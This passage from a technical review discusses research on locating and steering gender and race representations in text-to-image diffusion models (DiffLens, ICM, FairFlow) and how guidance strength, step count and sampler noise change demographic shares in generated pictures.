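F is the classifier's probability for a class such as "male", and s′ is a baseline set of feature values. The average slope is taken as all the features move gradually from the baseline to their actual values. Suppose a feature rises from 0 to 4, and each unit adds 0.05 to the probability of "male" on average. Its score is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Another feature could rise from 0 to 10 and still score 0 if the classifier ignores what it represents, such as a bright background. The method adds up the scores over 1,000 pictures and keeps the features with the highest totals, 30 in the main setting.

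The third stage changes these features during generation. Shi and colleagues pick a gender at random and multiply its features by 1.4 to 1.5. They then add only the resulting change to the original activations:

h_new = h + W_dec(s_new − s)

Anything that the autoencoder failed to capture in h therefore stays in place. Without this step, every picture would pass through an imperfect reconstruction.

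They tested DiffLens on four jobs, doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist, with 500 pictures per job. FairFace, a face classifier, measured the groups. The score is the Fairness Discrepancy (FD), the Euclidean distance between the groups' shares and an even split. If one gender's share is 0.5 + x and the other's is 0.5 − x, then

FD = √(x² + x²) = 1.414 · x

The unmodified model had an average FD of 0.564, so x is 0.564 / 1.414 = 0.40, which corresponds to a 90/10 split. DiffLens reduced the FD to 0.046, or roughly 53/47. These percentages are approximate because FD uses the classifier's probabilities instead of a count. The larger share in each split is the majority gender in a typical job, which is men for some of the four jobs and women for others.

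DiffLens's average FD of 0.046 across the four jobs limits how unbalanced any one of them could be. If three jobs had a perfect FD of 0, the fourth could reach at most 4 × 0.046 = 0.184, or a 63/37 split. DiffLens must therefore have balanced nurses far better than Li and colleagues' method did in their own test, where the split was 81/19. Shi and colleagues also ran Li's method on their four jobs and measured an FD of 0.305, or 72/28. The original paper's results for doctors, nurses and receptionists convert to a similar average FD of about 0.30.

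The success with nurses may also mean that "male" features in h-space are at least weakly active in many runs for "nurse", even though the unmodified model draws almost no men. Scaling multiplies a feature's value, so it cannot strengthen a feature whose value is 0. The paper does not report the values of these features, which would allow a direct check.

### What the DiffLens ablation and the race results add

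To see which stage accounts for the method's effect, Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They used P2, a model that generates celebrity-style faces without a prompt, rather than Stable Diffusion. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in the last column measures how far the generated pictures are from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Version tested on P2 | Gender FD | Approximate split | FID |
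|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.226 | 66/34 | 33.4 |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 63/37 | 34.3 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 0.303 | 71/29 | 32.7 |
| Neurons chosen by attribution | 0.072 | 55/45 | 41.7 |
| Autoencoder features chosen by attribution (DiffLens) | 0.002 | 50/50 | 31.9 |

Most of the improvement in gender balance comes from using attribution to choose which features to change. Choosing the most active features instead made the split worse, presumably because many of them had little to do with gender. The autoencoder matters more for picture quality, since changing ordinary neurons instead raised the FID by about eight points. It is not essential for balance in P2, where an older method that adds a single learned vector to h-space reached an FD of 0.003. The same method had a much worse FD of 0.408 in Stable Diffusion, so results on a face model without prompts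 are a poor guide to how well a method will balance pictures of jobs.

DiffLens does much worse on race. With four groups (white, Black, Asian and Indian), its FD in Stable Diffusion fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. If the three smaller groups are equal in size, the largest group's share fell from about 73% to 60%, compared with 25% in an even split. Li's vectors lowered FD to 0.175, which puts the largest share at about 40% under the same assumption. Shi and colleagues suggest that race is harder to define and measure from appearance, and that uneven training data may make it harder to learn. Those explanations can't fully account for the result, because Li's method did better in the same test.

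The researchers also scaled the features unevenly, multiplying "Black" features by 5, "Asian" and "Indian" features by 1.5, and "white" features by 1. A single strength presumably would not have worked for every group. Someone using DiffLens on a new model would need to retune these values and check them on jobs not used in the tuning.

Both the choice of features and the final score depend on classifiers. The first classifier was trained on pictures whose prompts named a gender, an age and a race, such as "a male old Indian person". Attribution then found features that help this classifier recognise a man, but it did not directly measure which features make Stable Diffusion draw a man when the prompt contains "doctor". The evidence for the word "causally" in the paper's abstract comes from the third stage, where scaling the features changes the pictures.

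Some of the features Shi and colleagues inspected correspond to short hair, a moustache and a sideways pose. Changing hair and pose may be enough to change FairFace's label, so some of the improvement could come from giving people more stereotyped hair. The similarity scores between the original and altered pictures don't test this. Human annotators could judge whether the women in the balanced set vary in appearance as much as those in the original one.

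DiffLens, like Li's method, pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen gender. Neither experiment removes the gender features from ordinary runs, so it is still unknown whether "doctor" normally produces men through those features.

### Which layers distinguish men from women

These h-space methods all use a layer chosen in advance, the bottleneck. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) instead search the denoiser for the layers where gender is easiest to read. A U-Net has cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, and self-attention layers, in which each position in the image draws on other positions.

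The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and saved the activations after each attention layer, averaged over the image. A CLIP-based classifier labelled the gender of the person in each finished picture. The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and denoising step to predict that label.

Using one neutral prompt and labelling the pictures afterwards keeps the text the same in every run, so the probe has to detect how the pictures differ. In a simpler test, where half of the prompts said "a man" and half said "a woman", a probe could succeed by detecting which word was in the prompt.

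Probes worked best near the middle of the U-Net for both self-attention and cross-attention layers, which supports the earlier focus on the bottleneck. They were generally more accurate after self-attention. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention controls details that the prompt leaves unspecified.

The arithmetic of attention makes this plausible. The output of an attention layer at one position is a weighted sum,

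a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where the a's are weights and the v's are the vectors it draws on. In cross-attention, the v's come from the prompt. For "a photo of a person", one layer has the same v's in every run, and only the weights differ between a picture that becomes a man and one that becomes a woman. In self-attention, the v's come from the half-formed picture itself, which is different in each run.

The difference between those two pictures must begin in the starting noise, since the prompt is the same. The noise might happen to favour long hair in one part of the image and a beard in another. Self-attention exchanges information across the image and can turn such conflicting hints into one consistent face. When the prompt is "a photo of a woman", gender is already in its vectors, and cross-attention can deliver it to every position. In one example with SANA, a transformer model, the researchers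 replaced the text in a single cross-attention layer with "a photo of a woman", and the male doctor in the picture became a woman.

This explains how one neutral prompt can give a man in one picture and a woman in the next, but not why "nurse" gives almost only women. The word is the same in every run, so cross-attention could push every picture strongly towards showing a woman. A probe that compares runs of the same prompt would miss this effect because it is equal in all of them. The text may set the probability of each gender, while self-attention determines which one appears in a given picture. The neutral prompts listed in the paper don't name jobs, so they can't separate these two roles.

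The method also needs examples of both outcomes. When Stable Diffusion produced too few old people from neutral prompts, Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair". If the model generated only one gender for a job, they would have to add a similar hint, and the prompt would no longer be neutral.

### Steering after self-attention

Zaleska and colleagues used the probes to steer image generation and test whether these layers affect the picture. Each probe has a vector of weights that points from one gender towards the other. They scaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the activations of two to four self-attention layers. They began after step 15 because the probes for earlier steps were less accurate. They call the method Implicit Choice-Modification (ICM).

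They tested it the same way as Shi and colleagues and compared its scores with those in the DiffLens paper. In a separate experiment, they steered the same blocks after either self-attention or cross-attention. The race percentages in the table are again calculated by assuming that the three smaller groups are equal in size.

| Method in Stable Diffusion | Gender FD | Majority gender | Race FD | Largest racial group |
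|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.564 | 90% | 0.558 | 73% |
| Li and colleagues' vectors | 0.305 | 72% | 0.175 | 40% |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 53% | 0.401 | 60% |
| ICM, main comparison | 0.087 | 56% | 0.266 | 48% |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 56% | 0.298 | 51% |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 76% | 0.428 | 62% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the type of layer matters. Steering after self-attention reduced the majority gender's share to 56%, while steering the same blocks after cross-attention left it at 76%. The FID was 118 in both cases, so the better balance did not reduce image quality. Differences in effective steering strength may complicate the comparison, because a vector of the same length would change activations after cross-attention proportionally less if those activations are normally larger.

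Fine-tuning gave less consistent results. When Zaleska and colleagues retrained the selected layers instead of steering them, self-attention did somewhat better on gender (an FD of 0.463, against 0.535 for cross-attention) but worse on age and race. The outputs were far from balanced on all of these measures. Self-attention's advantage appeared with steering but not consistently with retraining, which is weak support for the paper's claim that self-attention is the "true locus" of the decision.

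The paper's abstract claims better debiasing than earlier methods, but the table only partly supports this. DiffLens does better than ICM on gender and age, with an FD of 0.049 on age compared with ICM's 0.133. ICM does better than DiffLens on race, though Li's vectors beat both. ICM also preserves more of the original picture when changing age, and it needs no sparse autoencoder. For someone concerned only with gender in these four jobs, the published scores favour DiffLens.

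### Open choices and stated choices

Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a man differently when the prompt asks for one than when it doesn't. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or from "a photo of a person" in runs that happened to produce a man. The probes were right 62% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 71% of the time for women and 89% for people with dark hair.

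The researchers infer that the two cases involve different mechanisms, but the result is not enough to show this. The prompts contain different words, which could leave traces in the activations even if the same layers determined the person's gender in both cases. People may also look more stereotyped when the prompt names their gender, which would give the probes another difference to detect.

Another result in the paper suggests that the two cases have much in common. Steering vectors learned from neutral prompts gave a gender FD of 0.089, and those learned from prompts that named a gender gave 0.087. The scores for the gendered prompts are identical to ICM's gender scores in the main comparison, so the paper's headline result on gender appears to use vectors from explicit prompts, even though its argument is about implicit choices. Neutral prompts were better at keeping the altered pictures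 close to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.883 instead of 0.850.

Both results would fit a simpler account, in which gender stated in the prompt enters through cross-attention, but the directions for "man" and "woman" in later self-attention layers are largely the same whether the gender came from the text or from the noise. Copying self-attention activations from a "male doctor" run into a "doctor" run, layer by layer, could test this. Comparing the results for doctors and nurses would show whether the same layers control gender for both jobs.

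### Larger models

Zaleska and colleagues studied which person SDXL depicts when given the prompt "a photo of the USA president". The pictures usually showed Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The researchers used probes to select 20 of the 70 self-attention layers and steered 100 pictures towards Obama.

| Layers steered in SDXL | Success | CLIP similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
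| 20 selected by probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Changing the selected layers worked better than changing random ones and damaged the picture less than changing every layer. But changing random layers still worked about half the time, so the information is not confined to a small part of the network. The test also concerned the identity of famous people, so the probes might use different layers to distinguish male and female engineers.

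SANA's denoiser is a transformer with 20 blocks, each with separate self-attention and cross-attention layers. The researchers steered gender using the six self-attention layers whose probes were most accurate. In the examples they show, the backgrounds changed less than when they steered all 20 layers, but they give no gender split or FD for SANA. They report that steering ten selected layers in FLUX raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so the comparison between self-attention and cross-attention does not apply to it directly.

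## Where diffusion transformers bind gender and race to a job

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 lack a U-Net's bottleneck, so they have no obvious place to apply the methods that balanced images of doctors and nurses in Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), it was still unclear where these newer models represent visual concepts such as artistic styles.

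### Moving U-Net methods to a transformer

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) rebuilt two bottleneck methods for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large: Li and colleagues' learned vectors and *RespoDiff* (2025), which trains small modules to alter the bottleneck's activations. Because these models have no bottleneck, the researchers applied each method's change at a single "representative" transformer layer.

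They generated 4,500 pictures for each method on each model, each showing two to four people in one of 30 jobs. In FLUX, the majority gender made up 80% of all the people without correction, 80% with Li's vectors and 81% with RespoDiff. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, its share rose from 68% to 73% with either method. These figures pool all 30 jobs, so they understate the skew in individual jobs.

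The choice of layer may explain the failure, since an MM-DiT has no obvious layer to modify like the bottleneck in a U-Net. Applying RespoDiff's change to every layer made the images incoherent. *RespoDiff* itself applied its modules to the text representations in Flux-mini, a smaller model, and reported a substantial fall in gender bias.

### Tracing the group word through the layers

Chen and colleagues used causal tracing to search for suitable layers in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They took pairs of prompts that name the same job but different groups, such as "male nurse" and "female nurse", and generated both pictures from the same starting noise. They then reran the first prompt and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the image positions with those from the second prompt's run. They did this only in early denoising, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0.7, and did not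 replace activations at the prompt's token positions.

The score for layer l is

C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched picture, second picture)

LPIPS automatically measures how different two pictures look. If the patched picture has an LPIPS distance of 0.3 from the picture of the female nurse, the layer scores 0.7. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs that differ in gender and pairs that differ in race.

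In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peak sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 are less distinct, so the researchers selected a group of high-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). They call all of these layers "semantic binding hubs".

LPIPS compares whole pictures, not perceived gender or race, so a layer can also score well by carrying differences in pose or background between the female and male nurse. Tracing pairs such as "red car" and "blue car" would show whether the peaks are specific to people, but the paper doesn't include this control. The peak at layer 18 could also reflect FLUX's design. The model has separate weights for text and image in its first 19 layers and a single stream after that. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does for Stable Diffusion 3, layer 18 is the last one before the switch.

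Averaging over gender and race may hide differences between them. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) ranked the components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by their contribution to visual attributes, and the ranking changed substantially with the attribute.

Work on language models gives another reason for caution. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. It also cites a 2023 finding that the layers identified by causal tracing are largely unrelated to the layers where edits work best. Locating FairFlow's hubs therefore doesn't establish whether they are good places to intervene, but the steering results help to answer that question.

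### Proposed roles for early, middle and late layers

Chen and colleagues also examined the attention weights at these layers, using two measures. The first is how widely attention spreads over the picture, from 0 (all on one position) to 1 (even across all positions). The second is how strongly the group word in the prompt, such as "female", contributes to the image positions. They calculate this by multiplying the attention from those positions to the word by the length of the vector that the word contributes.

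| Stage | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 | Attention pattern | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 and 1 | Spread over the whole picture | Setting the coarse structure |
| Middle | 18 | 3 | Strongest towards the group word | Bringing the group into the picture |
| Late | 54 | 19 onward | Strong and widely spread again | Making the whole picture consistent |

Layer 26 in FLUX doesn't fit this scheme, because its attention is weak on both measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that later layers process the information in their feed-forward parts, but they don't test this. The "middle" stage in Stable Diffusion 3 comes at layer 3, almost at the start of the network, so the two models are more similar in the order of their stages than in the depth at which those stages occur.

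High attention to a word shows where its content could enter the image, but doesn't establish that the image depends on it. Together, the attention pattern and the tracing scores are reasonable evidence that "female" in "female nurse" has much of its effect around layer 18 in FLUX. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" has no word for gender or race for the model to draw on.

### When the prompt leaves the group open

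The layers that make a model draw a woman when the prompt includes "female" may differ from those that make it draw a woman when the prompt includes "nurse" but no gender word. Zaleska and colleagues' U-Net results did not settle whether they differ.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using the activations of a diffusion transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some questions concerned details that the prompt left out, such as the letter's colour when the prompt was "capital letter a". By step 6 of 28, the language model answered these questions better than a vision-language model that saw a preview decoded at the same step. The activations therefore contain these details before they are easy to see in the preview.

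Scene layout and lighting were readable early, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved much more over later steps. Details stated in the prompt stayed about equally readable throughout. The paper's categories don't separate out gender, but *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers that predict gender from a generator's activations, and extended its search for skewed prompts to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

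FairFlow's tracing assumes that gender and race take shape early. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's steering experiments partly support this. They ran FLUX for 21 steps, assigned each person a random gender and race, and steered for eight of those steps. When steering started at step 4, people matched the assignment 74% of the time for both gender and race. When it started at step 6, they matched 65% of the time for gender and 59% for race. Starting later makes steering harder, but step 4 is already near the end of the window that Chen and colleagues traced (t is about 0.7 to 0.8), so gender and race are not fixed by then.

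None of this shows where the model selects a gender for a job. FairFlow can't show this either because, like the U-Net methods, it adds a gender direction instead of removing one from ordinary "nurse" runs.

### Feedback from the picture to the text

Chen and colleagues studied how the prompt's vectors change inside Stable Diffusion 3 by running three prompts per job from the same noise: the job alone, the job with its stereotyped group, and the job with the opposite group. Early in generation, the text features of the neutral prompt became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt and stayed that way.

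The researchers interpret this as a feedback loop. As the partly generated image of a nurse starts to look like a woman, the text vectors absorb that information through joint attention and then push the image further in the same direction.

The drift may have a simpler explanation. The text encoder may already place "nurse" slightly closer to "female nurse", and the text tokens also attend to one another, so this bias could grow without any influence from the image. Blocking attention from text to image and measuring the drift again would distinguish between the two explanations.

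A second experiment gives better evidence for part of the loop. When the researchers steered only the image positions, the text features of the neutral prompt moved towards the opposite group, so the image must influence the text features. The experiment doesn't show that the changed text features then influence the person's gender.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, a study of missing objects, supports both directions. It trained probes on FLUX's text tokens to predict whether an object named in the prompt would appear in the picture. The probes were near chance in early layers, where the text tokens have absorbed little from the image, but the best one reached 91% in the middle layers. Amplifying the signal for a missing object in the text tokens raised the score for prompts with six objects from 0.18 to 0.40. A similar loop for gender is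 plausible, though nobody has measured how much it adds to the skew.

### Steering at the selected layers

FairFlow learns one vector per hub layer for each group. Training uses prompt pairs from 30 jobs and runs the denoiser three times: on the first prompt, on the second, and on the first with the vectors added. It adjusts the vectors to minimise

L = L_hub + 0.2 · L_out + 0.01 · L_reg

L_hub is the squared distance between the steered activations and the second prompt's activations at the hub layers. L_out is the same distance for the denoiser's final prediction. L_reg is the squared length of the vectors, and penalizing it makes them less likely to also encode background or lighting.

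During generation, only from t = 1 to t = 0.7, the method adds a multiple of the vector to the image activations at each hub layer and rescales the result to the activations' original length. The vectors need to be learned. When Chen and colleagues instead subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, the gender score in Stable Diffusion 3 was 0.090, no better than the unmodified model's 0.113.

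The fairness score is

F = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

where pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. It is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. With two genders, F is twice the rarer gender's share, so 0.6 means a 70/30 split.

The test covered 100 jobs not used to find the layers or learn the vectors, with six pictures per job from the prompt "a photo of a face of a [job]". The comparison included Fair Diffusion, which adds instructions about the group; *FairImagen* (2025), which removes group-related directions from the text embeddings; Weak Guidance, which adds a group's embedding to the text; and BiasNeuron, which retrains selected neurons.

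| Method | FLUX: gender | FLUX: race | FLUX: both | SD 3: gender | SD 3: race | SD 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.323 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.508 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.174 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
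| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

FairFlow's gender scores may be better than they look. The paper doesn't specify whether F is averaged over jobs or calculated from all the pictures pooled together. Pooling seems unlikely, because 0.084 would then mean that 96% of the people FLUX generated had the same gender. If F is an average over jobs, a model that assigned gender at random, with equal odds, would score only about 0.69, not far above FairFlow's 0.600, because six pictures usually don't split three and three.

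Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked DeepFace, which labelled the people, on 1,832 generated faces whose prompts stated the group. It identified gender correctly for 92.7% of them, compared with 99.7% for FairFace. Errors at that rate can't account for a rise from 0.084 to 0.600. The check also makes DeepFace's errors less likely to fully explain the 40% male share among nurses that Gupta and Brown reported in SDXL. Even if every error were a woman labelled as a man, DeepFace would have mislabelled only about 15% of the women in this check, although faces from older models may be harder to classify.

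FairFlow slightly lowered picture quality in most settings. When it balanced gender in FLUX, the score on MUSIQ, an automatic quality measure, fell from 0.735 to 0.725. FairFlow's largest drop was from 0.749 to 0.670, when it balanced gender and race together in Stable Diffusion 3. Weak Guidance beat FairFlow on both fairness and quality in that setting. Fair Diffusion had the best gender score in Stable Diffusion 3, but its MUSIQ score fell to 0.484. FairFlow added only 0.056 seconds per picture.

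The choice of layers matters less than you would expect from the paper's account of sparse hubs. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering at random layers gave scores of 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race. This achieved about two thirds of FairFlow's improvement over the unmodified model, with slightly higher picture quality. Stronger steering at the random layers might have closed some of the remaining gap. The hubs are good places to steer, but information about gender and race is evidently accessible in much of the network.

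### Whether correcting the text is enough

Chen and colleagues argue that methods that change only the text miss bias that forms inside the denoiser. FairImagen's low scores fit this argument, since most of the skew remained after it removed group-related directions from the text. But the removal may have been incomplete, and results for the method vary. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's version, which altered only the summary vector, had little effect on FLUX but reduced the largest racial group's share in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 71% to 54%.

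Adding a group to the text usually works better than removing one. Weak Guidance, which adds a group, scored higher than FairImagen, which removes one, in five of the six settings. Sambandham and Schön also report that embedding arithmetic, which changes only FLUX's CLIP summary, generally made the people pictured more diverse in jobs with a severe gender skew, such as carpenter and judge. FairFlow also adds a group, so its advantage over FairImagen partly reflects the difference between adding and removing, and doesn't establish that the skew originates in the image activations.

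The text vectors have limits in pictures of several people. In FLUX, embedding arithmetic brought every racial group's share to within six percentage points of 25%, but the majority gender's share fell only from 80% to 72%. The pictures also matched their prompts less well (the CLIP score fell from 0.321 to 0.236). Because the same vector applies to everyone, the people within each picture became more alike.

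Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön therefore built a method to steer each person separately. A small network reads FLUX's attention maps at step 4 and outlines the people. The method then runs the denoiser once per person, with a different group vector added to the CLIP summary, and applies each result only inside that person's outline. In a blind comparison, raters preferred the steered pictures to the unmodified ones for diversity in 88.5% of judgments, counting ties as half.

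Gender still changed little in some jobs. The majority gender's share fell from 95% to 63% among cooks but stayed above 99% among CEOs, even though the method assigned genders at random. The largest racial group's share among CEOs did fall, from 93% to 47%. The CLIP vector may be too weak to override whatever makes FLUX's CEOs men, or step 4 may be too late to start steering for that job. Steering CEO images from the first step, in one run through the CLIP vector and in another at the hub layers, would help distinguish these explanations.

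## How sampling changes who is drawn and how they are shown

A user can change the gender balance of a model's pictures without altering its weights, by changing how the sampler uses the denoiser's predictions. The main settings are guidance strength, the number of steps and the amount of noise added during sampling.

### What guidance does to a group's share

Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty "null" prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

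guided prediction = n̂(∅) + w · [n̂(prompt) − n̂(∅)]

Here n̂(∅) is the noise predicted with the null prompt, n̂(prompt) is the noise predicted with the user's prompt, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, so guidance is off. Suppose that for one number in the latent, n̂(∅) is 0.10 and n̂(prompt) is 0.14. At w = 7.5, the default in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40.

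In the idealised account of guidance, the sampler draws a picture x with probability

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(job | x)^w

where p(x) is the picture's probability without a prompt and p(job | x) measures how well it fits the job. A higher w favours the pictures that fit best.

Take the invented job of kelp grader again. Suppose women make up 50% of the people a model draws without a prompt, and 30% of the kelp graders it draws at w = 1. Pictures of women then have a relative fit of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and pictures of men 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. If fit depends only on gender, the calculation at w = 2 is

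women: 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18

men: 0.5 × 1.4² = 0.98

Women's share is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.98), or about 16%. At w = 3 it is about 7%.

The result also depends on whom the model draws without a prompt. The table repeats the calculation for a model that draws women more often than men in that case.

| Women without a prompt | Women given the job, w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
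| 63% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 63% | 55% | 47% | 39% |
| 63% | 70% | 76% | 81% |

Guidance moves a job's share of women away from the null prompt's share, which can shrink the job's majority instead of enlarging it. In the third row, women are a small majority at w = 1, but their share is lower than under the null prompt, so guidance makes them a minority.

*How I Met Your Bias* shows the same effect in a toy experiment with a model trained on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own background colour. Strong guidance exaggerated the link between digit and colour for vivid colours such as red and green. The digit 9 usually had a grey background. Because grey is close to the average of all the colours, guidance pushed the pictures away from it, and grey almost disappeared.

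### Why real samplers depart from the calculation

At w = 7.5, the formula would leave women in only about 0.2% of the kelp grader pictures. Real models are much less extreme. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance strengths up to 12.5. At the strength with the most skew, the majority gender's share averaged about 83%.

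One reason is that fit varies within each gender. Suppose that one in ten pictures of women has a relative fit of 6 to "kelp grader" and the other nine don't fit at all. The average for women is still 0.6. But at w = 2 the average of the squared fits is 3.6, compared with 1.96 for men, and women's share rises from 30% to about 65%. High guidance gives extra weight to the best-fitting pictures in each group, so the group with the lower average can gain. Kim and colleagues prove that the idealised shares don't change with guidance strength if the whole distribution of fit is the same for both groups.

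Samplers also don't draw from the idealised distribution. The formula for guidance tilts the distribution separately at each noise level, and the tilted distributions don't form one consistent denoising process. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the intended distribution and makes pictures at the edge of what the prompt allows more likely as its strength rises. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, respond differently to guidance and that neither produces the idealised distribution.

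The general direction of the calculation is better supported than its numbers. Li and Jiao (2025) prove in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(job | x), so it does favour pictures that fit the prompt. But that average is over all pictures, so it doesn't settle which gender gains, as the example above shows. Finding out requires measuring the effect for each model and job.

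### Thirty-three jobs at five guidance strengths

Kim and colleagues measured it for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. They used the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by one of 33 jobs, with 100 pictures per job at each of five guidance strengths, and repeated the test three times. CLIP labelled the people. They split a model's skew into two parts:

total bias = (share at strength w − share at a reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share)

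"Guidance bias" is the difference between the results with and without guidance, and "model bias" is the difference between the results without guidance and the target. If a model draws 30% women without guidance and 16% at guidance strength 2, and the target is 50%, the guidance bias is −14 percentage points and the model bias is −20.

In FLUX.2, women's share of a job's pictures varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between guidance strengths 1 and 5. At the most skewed strength, the majority gender's share averaged 94%. Subtracting the full 15.9 points still leaves at least 78%, so most of FLUX.2's skew is present before guidance acts. Guidance increases the skew, and it is one possible cause of the amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched captions to prompts.

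Most of the change may happen at low guidance strengths. In a toy version of the experiment, with digits standing for jobs and two colours for genders, the colour shares were within two percentage points of the training data when guidance was off. About two thirds of the later change in those shares came between the two lowest strengths tested. A user who lowers guidance from 10 to 7 may therefore see little difference.

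The researchers also asked why image generators exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. They took 25 jobs with US workforce figures, used four prompt wordings for each, and compared images generated at the lowest and highest guidance strengths.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority jobs: prompts where guidance raised men's share | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority jobs: prompts where guidance raised women's share | 70.8% | 39.6% |
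| Share of women at which guidance has no effect | 61% | 63% |

The last row is the estimated point at which guidance switches from raising men's share to raising women's. It is above 50% in both models, which is consistent with the null prompt producing more women than men. In FLUX.2, guidance lowered women's share or left it unchanged in most prompts for female-majority jobs, as in the third row of the kelp grader table. In Stable Diffusion 3, the difference between the two kinds of job is small, about four points with roughly 50 prompts in each group.

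To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt's embedding towards "male". The neutral points moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and the asymmetry shrank. This is good evidence because they changed only the null prompt. They suggest that the female lean could be a by-product of developers' attempts to rebalance gender in training, but neither model's training data is public. If they are right, those attempts also caused guidance to shift images towards men when a prompt names a job.

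The StayFair correction shifts the null prompt for each job so that the gender shares at the lowest and highest guidance strengths are about equal. In FLUX.2, the variation in gender share fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the majority gender's share at the worst strength fell from 94% to 86%. The method aims to hold the gender split steady as guidance changes, so it leaves the model bias in place.

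Changing the guidance strength can also shift the gender balance of models that other methods have already balanced. Developers fine-tuned one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for balance at strength 7.5, but women's share still varied by 19.3 points between strengths 2.5 and 12.5. StayFair reduced this variation to 9.4 points. A fairness score measured at one guidance strength may therefore not hold at another that users can choose.

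The effect of guidance on racial shares is less predictable. In Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance raised the largest racial group's share among authors but lowered it among singers and scientists. With four racial groups, majority status was a poor predictor of whether a group's share would grow.

### More steps and more noise

*How I Met Your Bias* examines sampler settings other than guidance. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", used a deterministic sampler, and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. A vision-language model labelled the pictures. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so women's share varied between about one in 20 and one in 77.

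The researchers labelled between 673 and 7,127 pictures at each setting, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An automatic picture-quality score stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so beyond that point extra steps made more of the lawyers male without noticeably improving the pictures. But the test covered only one prompt in one model, and even the setting with the most women produced almost none.

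The researchers suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures away from the typical result, and that later steps repair the picture without undoing the change. Because the same weights give different gender splits at different step counts, it is unclear which split reflects what the model has learned. The researchers argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to the learned distribution. If so, using few steps can make a model look less skewed than it is.

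Some samplers also add random noise during denoising. In the researchers' digit models, more noise strengthened the bias, although they had expected it to produce more unusual pictures and weaken the bias. Their explanation is that most paths through denoising lead to the common combination of digit and colour, so a random jump from a rare path usually lands on a common one.

Noise affected the colour when it was added partway through generation, but had almost no effect at the very start or near the end. An observer could often guess the final colour while the digit was still very noisy. The researchers infer that bias appears early in generation, though they tested the timing only on digits.

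### The part that starting noise plays

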